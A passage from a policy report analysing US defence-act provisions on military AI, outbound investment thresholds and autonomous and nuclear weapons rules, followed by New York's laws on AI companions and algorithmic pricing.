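The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism or "mission critical functions", a category that could cover a lot. The secretary must take whatever steps seem necessary to reduce the risks, but the section does not require the secretary to tell Congress about a waiver.

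Section 6604 also requires the removal of DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems. Kraus notes that section 6604 targets the company's app, while section 1532 covers all of its models. Both provisions apply because of who made the AI, regardless of how safely it behaves.

### The COINS Act and its computing thresholds

The defence act also includes the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which restricts American investment in sensitive technology, including AI, semiconductors and high-performance computing, in China and other "countries of concern". Kraus thinks it may be the defence act's most significant step towards separating the US and Chinese technology sectors.

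President Biden first ordered these restrictions in 2023 under emergency economic powers, and the Treasury then issued detailed regulations that took effect in January 2025. Those regulations remained in place after the COINS Act passed, as Kraus wrote in February 2026. The act gives the Treasury clear statutory authority to modify them. A president can end a programme that rests only on an executive order by revoking the order, but ending this one outright would now take an act of Congress.

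For AI, the regulations depend partly on the number of computing operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a developer uses to train a system:

| Training computation | Effect on an American investor |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations | Must notify the Treasury |
| More than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
| More than 10²⁵ operations | May not invest |

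The ban can also apply at any amount of computation if a system is intended for certain military, intelligence or mass surveillance purposes.

Suppose an American fund wants to buy a stake in a Chinese start-up. The start-up is training a language model on 2,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip performs 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) useful operations per second. Sixty days is about 5.18 million seconds, so the total is 2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 5.18 × 10⁶, or about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations. This is 41 times the notification threshold and less than half the general limit, so the fund may invest but must notify the Treasury.

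With 5,000 chips, the same training run would use about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, and the fund could not invest. The fund also could not invest in the 2,000-chip version if the start-up trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations is above the lower limit that applies to such data.

These thresholds resemble the ones that some dedicated AI acts use to define frontier models, but here they apply to American investors. A developer can still train any model it likes with other funding, and an American developer that trains a far larger model at home has no duty under them.

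The act authorises $150 million a year for two years to run the programme. Kraus calculates that this is about nine times the yearly amount the Treasury requested in early 2024. The money still depends on appropriations. Kraus describes the Trump administration's effort to approve sales of high-performance AI chips to China as an exception to the general policy of separation.

### The Pentagon's strategy puts speed first

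On 9 January 2026, three weeks after the act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that prioritised speed. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. It calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and creates a Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth said would target anything that slows the spread of AI capabilities.

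The strategy can't cancel a statute, and most of the new duties are compatible with the strategy anyway. Section 1533 lists "rapid development or procurement" among the purposes of the assessment framework. Congress left the standards to the department, which had just announced a higher tolerance for risk. The team can write undemanding standards, and the secretary can give heavy weight to the drawbacks of delay under section 1513. Kraus therefore suspects that the framework will be less safety-oriented in practice than its text suggests.

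Section 1533 requires compliance with "ethical principles" without naming the AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, so the team could apply whatever principles the department currently holds. The Pentagon built a programme called Responsible AI around the 2020 principles. GAO reports that the January strategy changed the programme's emphasis to using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and made objectivity a main criterion for buying a model.

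The change in policy concerns a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had sought to restrict how the military could use its Claude models, particularly for some kinds of surveillance and warfare. Their relationship broke down in early 2026. Vincent reports that in May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The defence act's provisions on assessment and contractor security don't settle whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI.

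Kraus sees less conflict over cybersecurity because Hegseth has included secure use in the department's idea of responsible AI. The Pentagon is therefore most likely to put its full effort into the security provisions, sections 1512 and 1513.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 followed on 5 June 2026. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing processes, with the aim of "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". That deadline, 3 October 2026, fell about eight months before the assessment framework is due. The Pentagon therefore has to speed up its buying before the team has to finish the guidelines for judging what it buys, and Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how anyone would coordinate the two.

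A purchase under the new processes could still use older tests, but the Pentagon will find it harder to withdraw a model after thousands of people rely on it. The department has already opened a portal called GenAI.mil to millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors. On 31 August 2026, it announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The announcement came nine months before the framework's deadline and 16 months before the deadline for assessing major systems.

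### What the public can see so far

Most of the act's 2026 deadlines had passed by early December, but the public has few ways to find out whether the Pentagon met them. The table lists the main dates and who is entitled to hear about each.

| Date | Section | What is due | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2026 | 1532 | Removal of DeepSeek and High Flyer AI | Nobody |
| 1 April 2026 | 1535 | Steering committee | Nobody |
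| 1 April 2026 | 1534 | Sandbox task force | Congress, by 1 August |
| 1 June 2026 | 1533 | Assessment team | Congress, within 30 days |
| 16 June 2026 | 1512 | AI cybersecurity policy | Congress, by 31 August |
| 16 June 2026 | 1513 | Update on contractor security | Congress |
| 18 December 2026 | 6602 | List of reusable intelligence AI | Nobody |
| 1 January 2027 | 1533 | Lead offices for AI applications | Congress, within 30 days |
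| 31 January 2027 | 1535 | Steering committee's report | Congress and the public |
| 1 June 2027 | 1533 | Assessment framework | Congress, within 30 days |
| 1 January 2028 | 1533 | Assessments of major systems | Congress, within 30 days |

Basumallik and colleagues found no public material, as of 30 June 2026, showing whether the steering committee existed or had met. They point out that the Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the act doesn't require it to announce the committee. There appears to have been no public announcement since 30 June about the committee or the section 1533 assessment team. The act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress once the team exists, and it may have done so in private.

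The office of the chief digital and AI officer has to lead the assessment work. It used to report to the deputy defence secretary, but in August 2025 the Pentagon moved it to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office and said that its mission and existing programmes would stay the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

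The office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI positions as of February 2026, according to GAO findings reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, reports that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation. The department's Responsible AI council stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 Responsible AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

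GAO's findings concern an older programme, not the section 1533 team. But the same office has to run both, and section 1533 gives the new team no staff of its own. The council's history also suggests that the steering committee could go for months without meeting, and that outsiders might learn of it only when an auditor asks.

A report to Congress on AI security could meet its deadline and still get little attention. The number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures in Fortune (2026), and the Pentagon now uses AI to write some of them. Committees can't examine each one closely.

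## How do rules on autonomous and nuclear weapons grow from one defence bill to the next?

Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives its review policy for autonomous weapons. It was the third provision on that policy in three years. The policy is an internal Pentagon document, and the defence acts have so far only required the Pentagon to provide information about how it applies the policy. The Senate's draft for fiscal year 2027 would turn much of the policy into law.

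### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), numbered 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its rules for designing, testing and approving these weapons aim to make failures rarer and less harmful, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon.

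The directive's central rule is that people who command or operate a weapon must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify which levels are appropriate. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control.

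Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a stretch of coast for two hours and attack any air-defence radar it detects. The commander has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, and the drone selects the particular radar. This can satisfy the rule as Sayler reads it. If a civilian airport on that coast has its own radar, the same order may involve too little judgment, but the Pentagon decides how much is enough.

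Autonomous weapons normally need two approvals, one before formal development and one before the military uses them in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve operational use. Laboratory work and early field experiments come before the first review, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told the trade publication Breaking Defense when the revised directive came out. Some weapons are exempt from both reviews, including certain human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attacks.

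The deputy defence secretary can also waive one or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need", and can rewrite the directive. Kathleen Hicks approved the current version as deputy secretary in 2023, without needing a vote in Congress.

### Three years of notices

Congress began by asking for information. Basumallik and colleagues trace three provisions, each of which covers something that the earlier ones missed.

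| Defence act | What the Pentagon must send to the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | A briefing on any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days of the change |
| FY2025 | A report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including any with a waiver | Every year until 31 December 2029 |
| FY2026, section 1061 | A written notice of any waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

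Under the 2025 act alone, the committees might have learned of a waiver many months after the deputy secretary granted it. Section 1061 shortens the delay to 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, but the Pentagon can add a classified annex.

The notices still have gaps. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to tell the committees when it extends a waiver beyond the expected duration, and that older waivers might not appear in later annual reports. They propose a further notice when a waiver is extended, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

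The larger limitation is that all three duties apply after the decision. The Pentagon can change the directive, approve a weapon or skip the reviews, and still comply with the statute by reporting this later. Committee members who object can question officials or try to cut a programme's funding, but none of the three provisions lets them stop the weapon.

### Nuclear weapons

The rule on nuclear weapons has developed differently. It began in 2023, when Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed prohibiting AI from launching nuclear weapons. Their bipartisan proposal did not become law. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 then made it US policy that the use of AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a statement of policy is not binding, so departing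 from it does not break the law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee returned to a ban in its draft for 2027. It would categorically prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The ban would not cover the choice of nuclear targets. A separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026 would have covered it, but the committee did not adopt that part. Under the committee's text, an AI system could therefore recommend which sites to strike, and an officer with a few minutes to decide could accept the list, as long as a person made the decision to launch. The ban is probably one of the easiest military AI proposals to apply, since it doesn't depend on how much human judgment is appropriate. It is also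 likely to require little change from the Pentagon, because it already fits stated US policy.

### How the Anthropic dispute changed the debate

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

The dispute drew attention to the weak legal status of Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons. A promise to use a model only lawfully is as strong as the law behind it, and the directive was a policy that the Pentagon could waive or rewrite. A weapon that skipped the directive's reviews would not necessarily break any statute.

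Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them. A supplier and the department could sign a contract that excludes such weapons and later find that they meant different things by the term.

On 5 June, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 required Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a yearly review to keep up with AI's capabilities. The memorandum also ordered faster buying of AI models. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a once obscure document now at the centre of an argument about whether the military has adequate safeguards.

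A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, warning that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing, sped up deployment or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The 2024 act already required the Pentagon to explain any change to the defence committees after making it, but Gallego wanted answers beforehand.

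Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in the same few weeks. Two of these bills supplied most of the Senate committee's language. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, his counterpart on the defence appropriations subcommittee, introduced one on 8 June, two days before the committee finished its draft. Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam introduced the other. The Republican majority accepted the text into the base bill, so the text's supporters did not need to win a separate amendment vote.

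Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the committee's proposals to Anthropic's concerns, and they do address both uses the company had wanted to exclude. But a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, while Anthropic's contract terms could cover only Claude.

### What the Senate committee would require

The committee's draft would prohibit AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and the use of AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

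The second ban takes its key phrase from the directive, along with the uncertainty about what is appropriate. By itself it would mostly prohibit whatever the Pentagon had already decided was unacceptable. The rest of the draft gives the phrase more content. Weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include ways for people to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
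- give operators adequate monitoring data
- keep records of how they selected targets
- comply with the law of armed conflict, treaties and the rules of engagement.

The draft would also put the directive's existing review process into statute and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, possibly in the same year that its duties grow.

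Some of these requirements would be hard to apply to the weapons for which autonomy is most useful. A drone that has lost its radio link to jamming can't receive an order to stop. It might still comply if the Pentagon could count a time limit or a boundary set before launch as a way to end the attack, but not if operators had to be able to intervene throughout the flight. Under that stricter rule, the draft would restrict how the military uses drones.

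Senator Kelly added the idea of "ultimate human responsibility" to the defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Kelly's original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), requires the defence secretary to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise this responsibility over the use of force. The committee used nearly the same words.

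Responsibility is different from control, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved each target, just as commanders are responsible for their troops' actions. Kelly's bill defines the use of force as kinetic military force against a target, whether lethal or not. This would exclude cyberattacks, even though AI systems can carry them out with little human involvement.

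The Coons-Reed draft bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closer to explaining what "appropriate" means. It would require the secretary to sort weapons and AI systems by the level of human judgment needed to reduce the risk to the department's staff and to civilians. Operators would also have to be able to shut down a system that behaved in unintended or illegal ways. This shutdown requirement closely follows one of the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI, which the 2023 directive already includes. Putting it in statute would make it harder for the department to apply weaker principles in the AI assessments that the 2026 act requires.

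The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. The Arms Control Association concludes that the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The draft also asks the Pentagon to build the systems and staff support for using AI agents "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense (2026).

### What the House would require

The House passed its own bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. Basumallik and colleagues compare the two committees' texts on autonomous weapons. The House committee's text would give the Pentagon one year from enactment to update its policy on these weapons, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises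 and ends each use of force.

So the House text mainly covers who is answerable and leaves the Pentagon to write the rest. The Senate text also covers what the weapon must be able to do. If a drone struck the wrong building, the House text should make it possible to find the officer in charge. The Senate text would add a record of why the drone selected that building, and might have given the officer a way to stop the strike.

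The presidential memorandum also set an earlier deadline than the House provision. An act signed in December 2026 would give the Pentagon until December 2027, more than a year after the president's deadline for the update. The House provision could therefore lead to a second revision, or change very little if the first already met its terms.

Neither approach settles what would happen to waivers. The Senate text puts reviews into statute but doesn't directly mention the deputy secretary's power to waive them. Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether that power would survive. If it did, the Pentagon could skip the statutory reviews when short of time, as it can now skip those required by the directive. Otherwise, it would have to complete the reviews even in an emergency or ask Congress for an exception.

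### Incident reports and contractors

The Senate committee also proposed a central repository for the Pentagon's own data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Incident reports can show that several units have had the same problem, which each unit might otherwise treat as a one-off. Basumallik and colleagues write that the House and Senate drafts also contain provisions on reporting AI vulnerabilities within the department and on competition in AI purchasing.

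The bill that senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October would extend mandatory incident reporting to large AI contractors. It covers commercial frontier models that the Pentagon already uses. According to Vincent, the bill also directs the secretary to produce voluntary guidance on good practice for these contractors.

The Banks-Gillibrand bill came four months after the committee finished its draft, whereas the Coons-Reed proposal came just before. The Banks-Gillibrand sponsors would need negotiators from both chambers to add their bill to the final defence bill, or they would need to attach it to another bill. Otherwise it will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

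### The December 2026 text

The Senate committee formally reported its bill, S. 4784, on 15 June. The full Senate had not passed it by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the House's bill. Senators outside the committee had therefore not yet had a chance to amend the weapons rules on the floor.

House and Senate negotiators then produced a compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The text dated 8 December 2026 is a House bill with no number and no committee named to receive it. It is not law, because the House and Senate still have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it.

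The compromise is an example of a must-pass bill carrying other legislation. Its nine divisions include the yearly act for the intelligence agencies, an act for the State Department, a water projects act and the Fix Our Forests Act.

The titles on procurement and research include four provisions on acquiring, using or protecting autonomous systems and AI. Section 113 concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, and section 226 sets autonomy requirements for unmanned ships. Section 241 calls for a plan and report on reconnaissance units built around drones. Section 234 creates a pilot programme on automated tools for monitoring the security of data in AI systems.

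Two other provisions concern testing. Section 212 covers deputy directors for the operational testing office and access to its annual reports. Section 217 covers a test and evaluation repository at the Test Resource Management Center. This repository appears to be separate from the incident repository proposed by the Senate committee.

These titles don't show whether negotiators kept the rules on human judgment or nuclear launch, because such provisions usually come later in a defence act. In the 2026 act, the waiver notice was in Title X and the main AI governance provisions were in Title XV. The Senate committee's limits will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

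### More reporting, or a limit?

The provisions on autonomous weapons in the defence acts for 2024 to 2026 add reporting requirements but don't prohibit any weapon or require a particular degree of human control. The nuclear provision is a statement of policy. If the 2027 act added nothing, the directive would remain the main rule, and the annual reports would end in 2029.

The reports may still have helped Congress legislate. Members could draft the Senate text around a review process, a waiver and a phrase about human judgment that the defence committees had been following for three years. Even without a clearer definition, putting the phrase in statute would prevent a defence secretary from removing it by issuing a new directive.

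Defence acts can set firm limits when Congress wants them, even in rules that are renewed each year. The 2019 act effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The December text extends a ban on retiring F-22 fighter aircraft. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would prohibit reducing the number of intercontinental missiles and again bar spending on transferring detainees from Guantánamo Bay.

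These limits are all easy to check. Congress can count F-22s and missiles, and auditors can look for a named company's equipment, but they can't check for appropriate levels of human judgment in the same way. The Senate's proposed requirement to keep records of target selection would help, because inspectors could at least see whether the records exist.

Congress could also make an existing procedure checkable by tying funding to it. The Senate bill already uses this method elsewhere, for example by limiting travel funds for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. If a clause barred spending on the deployment of any autonomous weapon before its second review, the Pentagon could still decide what judgment is appropriate, but it could not skip the decision without breaking a spending rule. Any waiver would need limits, or the Pentagon could use it to avoid the review.

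The Pentagon also changes faster than the yearly bill cycle. The Senate bill would establish a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command while that bill was still pending, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress may end up writing rules for an organisation the Pentagon has already designed.

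Basumallik and colleagues suggest giving detailed rules on autonomous weapons a sunset clause of one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit them as the technology and the Pentagon's experience changed. This suits a bill that Congress takes up every year. But the limits would expire if a later Congress could not agree to renew them, and the Pentagon would then be bound only by whatever its directive required at the time.

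## What AI rules have budget and spending bills enacted?

New York's state budget for 2025–26 includes AI rules that bind private companies, whereas the AI provisions in the defence acts mostly bind the Pentagon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the budget on 9 May 2025. One of its bills, S3008C, contains rules on AI companions (chatbots that simulate a friend or partner) and on prices that algorithms set from personal data. The same bill covers online subscriptions, returns of goods and "buy now, pay later" loans, according to Steptoe's *New York Enacts Sweeping Consumer Protection Measures in 2026 Budget*.

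### The rule on AI companions

The bill added an Article 47 to the state's General Business Law. Under the definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user. It must do this in all of these ways:

- remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep it going
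- asking emotional questions that the user's message did not call for
- keeping up a conversation about matters personal to the user.

The relationship can be romantic or platonic. The definition excludes systems that a business uses only for customer service or only internally, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever runs the companion or provides it to users. The bill's text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), makes it unlawful to offer a companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing signs that a user may be suicidal or may self-harm. The protocol must at least refer such a user to a crisis service, such as the 988 telephone line. The operator only has to make "reasonable efforts", and Mondaq's *California and New York Launch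 AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law defines neither what is reasonable, beyond the referral, nor what counts as an expression of self-harm. "I want to die" is an easy case, but two operators could respond differently to a user who asks which bridges in the city have no railings, and both claim to comply.

Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Users must see or hear this notice at the start of an interaction, though it need appear then no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) reported that Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, argued that the interruption could stop people from becoming emotionally attached to a machine they already know is a machine. That is plausible, but the law doesn't require anyone to measure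 whether the notices have this effect.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the rule, by asking a court to stop a violation and to impose civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund that the same bill created. Users can't sue under Article 47. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* contrasts this with California's SB 243, a law on the same subject that lets individuals sue.

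### Is a general-purpose chatbot an AI companion?

Article 47 could apply to a few specialist apps or to some of the most widely used AI products, depending on how its conditions are read. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT can remember earlier sessions and discuss a user's divorce for as long as the user likes. The condition about emotional questions is harder to meet. If a user mentions a bad day at work and the chatbot asks how they are coping, the question arguably responds to the message. If the chatbot opens the next day's session by asking whether the user still feels lonely, the question probably goes beyond any request.

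*New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, a guide from the law firm Manatt, reads the definition broadly to include chatbots that act as companions as well as those built for that purpose. A developer can argue that the statute covers systems "designed to simulate" a relationship, so it may not apply when a user develops a relationship with an office assistant. The developer can also argue that it mainly designs and markets the product for efficiency or research, but that argument is weaker if its advertisements show people confiding in the product.

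A bill the legislature passed in June 2026 gives some support to the narrow reading. It regulates a "covered AI companion", a much wider category that includes any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation in ordinary language. Legislators would have had less reason to write the new definition if they had thought the 2025 one already covered such systems. But a court would give limited weight to what a legislature did a year later, and no court appears to have ruled on the point. A cautious developer can avoid the question by adding the crisis referral and the notices anyway, since both take little work.

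### The rule on prices

The other rule applies when a business uses an algorithm and a shopper's personal data to set the price that shopper sees. The enacted text, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, requires the business to put this sentence next to the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

Suppose a grocery app charges $11 for coffee to customers whose history shows that they rarely compare prices, and $9 to everyone else. The app has to show the required disclosure. It would not have to if it raised the price to $11 for every customer at 6 pm, because that uses no personal data. The disclosure gives the shopper little information, since the app need not reveal which data it used or that other people pay $9. The app may also keep charging both prices.

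The law defines an algorithm as an automated process that follows a set of rules, so it covers simple formulas as well as machine-learning models. It exempts insurers, many financial institutions, discounts for existing subscribers, and ride services that use location data only to calculate a fare from distance and time.

Enforcement is more lenient than for AI companions. The attorney general must first send a letter that specifies the violation and gives the business time to correct it. The attorney general can go to court only if the violation continues, and the penalty is at most $1,000 per violation. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a retailer with many New York customers could still face a large total penalty if a court counted each displayed price separately.

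### Why these rules went through the budget

New York's constitution gives the governor the leading role in the budget. The governor submits the spending bills, along with other bills that change state law. Legislators can strike out or reduce items in a spending bill, or add separate items, but they can't rewrite the governor's text. They have more freedom to amend the accompanying bills, such as S3008C. The fiscal year starts on 1 April, and state law withholds legislators' pay if they miss the date. Hochul signed the 2025 budget more than five weeks late.

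New York's governor and the leaders of the two legislative chambers negotiate the budget as one package. The New York Governor's Office's *Governor Hochul Announces Agreement on FY 2027 State Budget* (2026) describes a $268 billion agreement, reached in May 2026, that covered child care, car insurance, limits on immigration enforcement, 3D-printed guns, environmental reviews for housing, and AI chatbots. A legislator who objects only to an AI rule has to vote against a whole bill that colleagues have negotiated for months. A company that wants to remove the rule has to persuade one of the three negotiators to use bargaining power on it.

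The companion rule had support from the governor and in both chambers of the legislature. Morrison Foerster trace it to Governor Hochul's budget proposal. According to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, it drew on two bills by Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee. In the Assembly, Clyde Vanel introduced a separate bill on 13 March 2025 that would have added the same Article 47. That bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), begins with the heading "Part" and a blank where the number should be. Parts are the units of a New York budget bill, so the drafter probably expected the text to be included in one.

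### Challenges in court, and enforcement so far

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued on 2 July 2025, six days before the pricing rule was due to start. It argued that the state was violating the First Amendment by compelling its members to speak. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on 8 October, as Stempel reported for Reuters. US courts generally let states require businesses to disclose facts about what they sell, and The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* notes that the court found this disclosure "plainly factual". The state had held off enforcing the rule during the case, and the rule took effect on 10 November 2025.

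The retailers appealed, and the state filed its response, the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026), with the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit on 10 February. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group on the retailers' side, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). The retailers' position has some force, because the same stark sentence must accompany even a personalised discount for a new customer. A ruling against the state could affect other compulsory notices about AI, although "you are not communicating with a human" is harder to dispute as a fact than a description of how a price was set.

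When New York's algorithmic pricing disclosure rule took effect, Attorney General Letitia James asked the public to report businesses that broke it, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Some businesses have complied, and Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* mentions the required disclosure appearing in food delivery apps. Warning letters can stay private, so a lack of lawsuits doesn't mean nobody is enforcing the rule.

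No lawsuit under Article 47 appears to have become public since it took effect on 5 November 2025. Attorneys general have used other powers instead. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their general consumer protection laws, accusing its chatbot of hurting children and deceiving adults. That month, James and other attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a companion chatbot company. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they wanted the court to impose safeguards on any sale, because a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings. Article 47 doesn't cover what happens to these records when a company fails, and a daily fine is unlikely to deter a company that can't pay its debts.

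### What New York did in 2026

In 2026 New York added two rules on chatbots and minors, one through the budget and the other through an ordinary bill. The legislature also passed an ordinary bill that would ban prices based on personal data, and the governor has until the end of the year to decide on it.

| Measure | Vehicle | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion rule (Article 47) | 2025–26 budget | In force since 5 November 2025 |
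| Notice of personalised prices | 2025–26 budget | In force since 10 November 2025, after a court challenge |
| AI companions off by default for minors on social and gaming platforms | 2026–27 budget | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors (Article 48) | Ordinary bill | Signed on 28 October 2026; starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Ban on individual prices based on personal data | Ordinary bill | Passed in June 2026; the governor has until the end of the year to decide |
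| Warning that AI output may be inaccurate | Ordinary bill | Vetoed on 20 November 2026 |

New York's 2026–27 budget contained the Safe by Design Act, which covers children's use of social media and gaming platforms. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1540* requires platforms to check users' ages and switch off any built-in AI companion for those under 18, though a parent can switch it back on. The law is narrower than the governor's announcement, which described this as disabling AI chatbots for children. The New York State Senate's *Section 1539* (2026) uses the 2025 definition of a companion, including its exclusions, and also exempts game characters that stay within the fiction of the game. A platform could argue that its general assistant is not a companion and leave it on.

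The ordinary bill that became Article 48 goes much further. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the wide "covered AI companion" category. It keeps the exclusions for customer service, research and efficiency tools only where the system can't respond on other topics, so it should cover most general-purpose chatbots. It bans twelve kinds of feature for minors. For example, a chatbot may not claim to be human, flatter the user, present outputs as its own opinions, encourage secrecy, or use personal information that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier. Operators must determine users' ages and withhold these features from anyone whose age they haven't yet determined. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Article 47 remains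 in force alongside Article 48.

This strict rule passed as an ordinary bill, not as part of a budget. The Assembly approved it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Hochul, who was running for re-election, signed it a few days before voters went to the polls. The pricing ban, the One Fair Price Act, also passed as an ordinary bill. It would replace a notice requirement for retailers with a ban, while still allowing genuine discounts and loyalty schemes, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. New York City's council voted for a similar ban in November.

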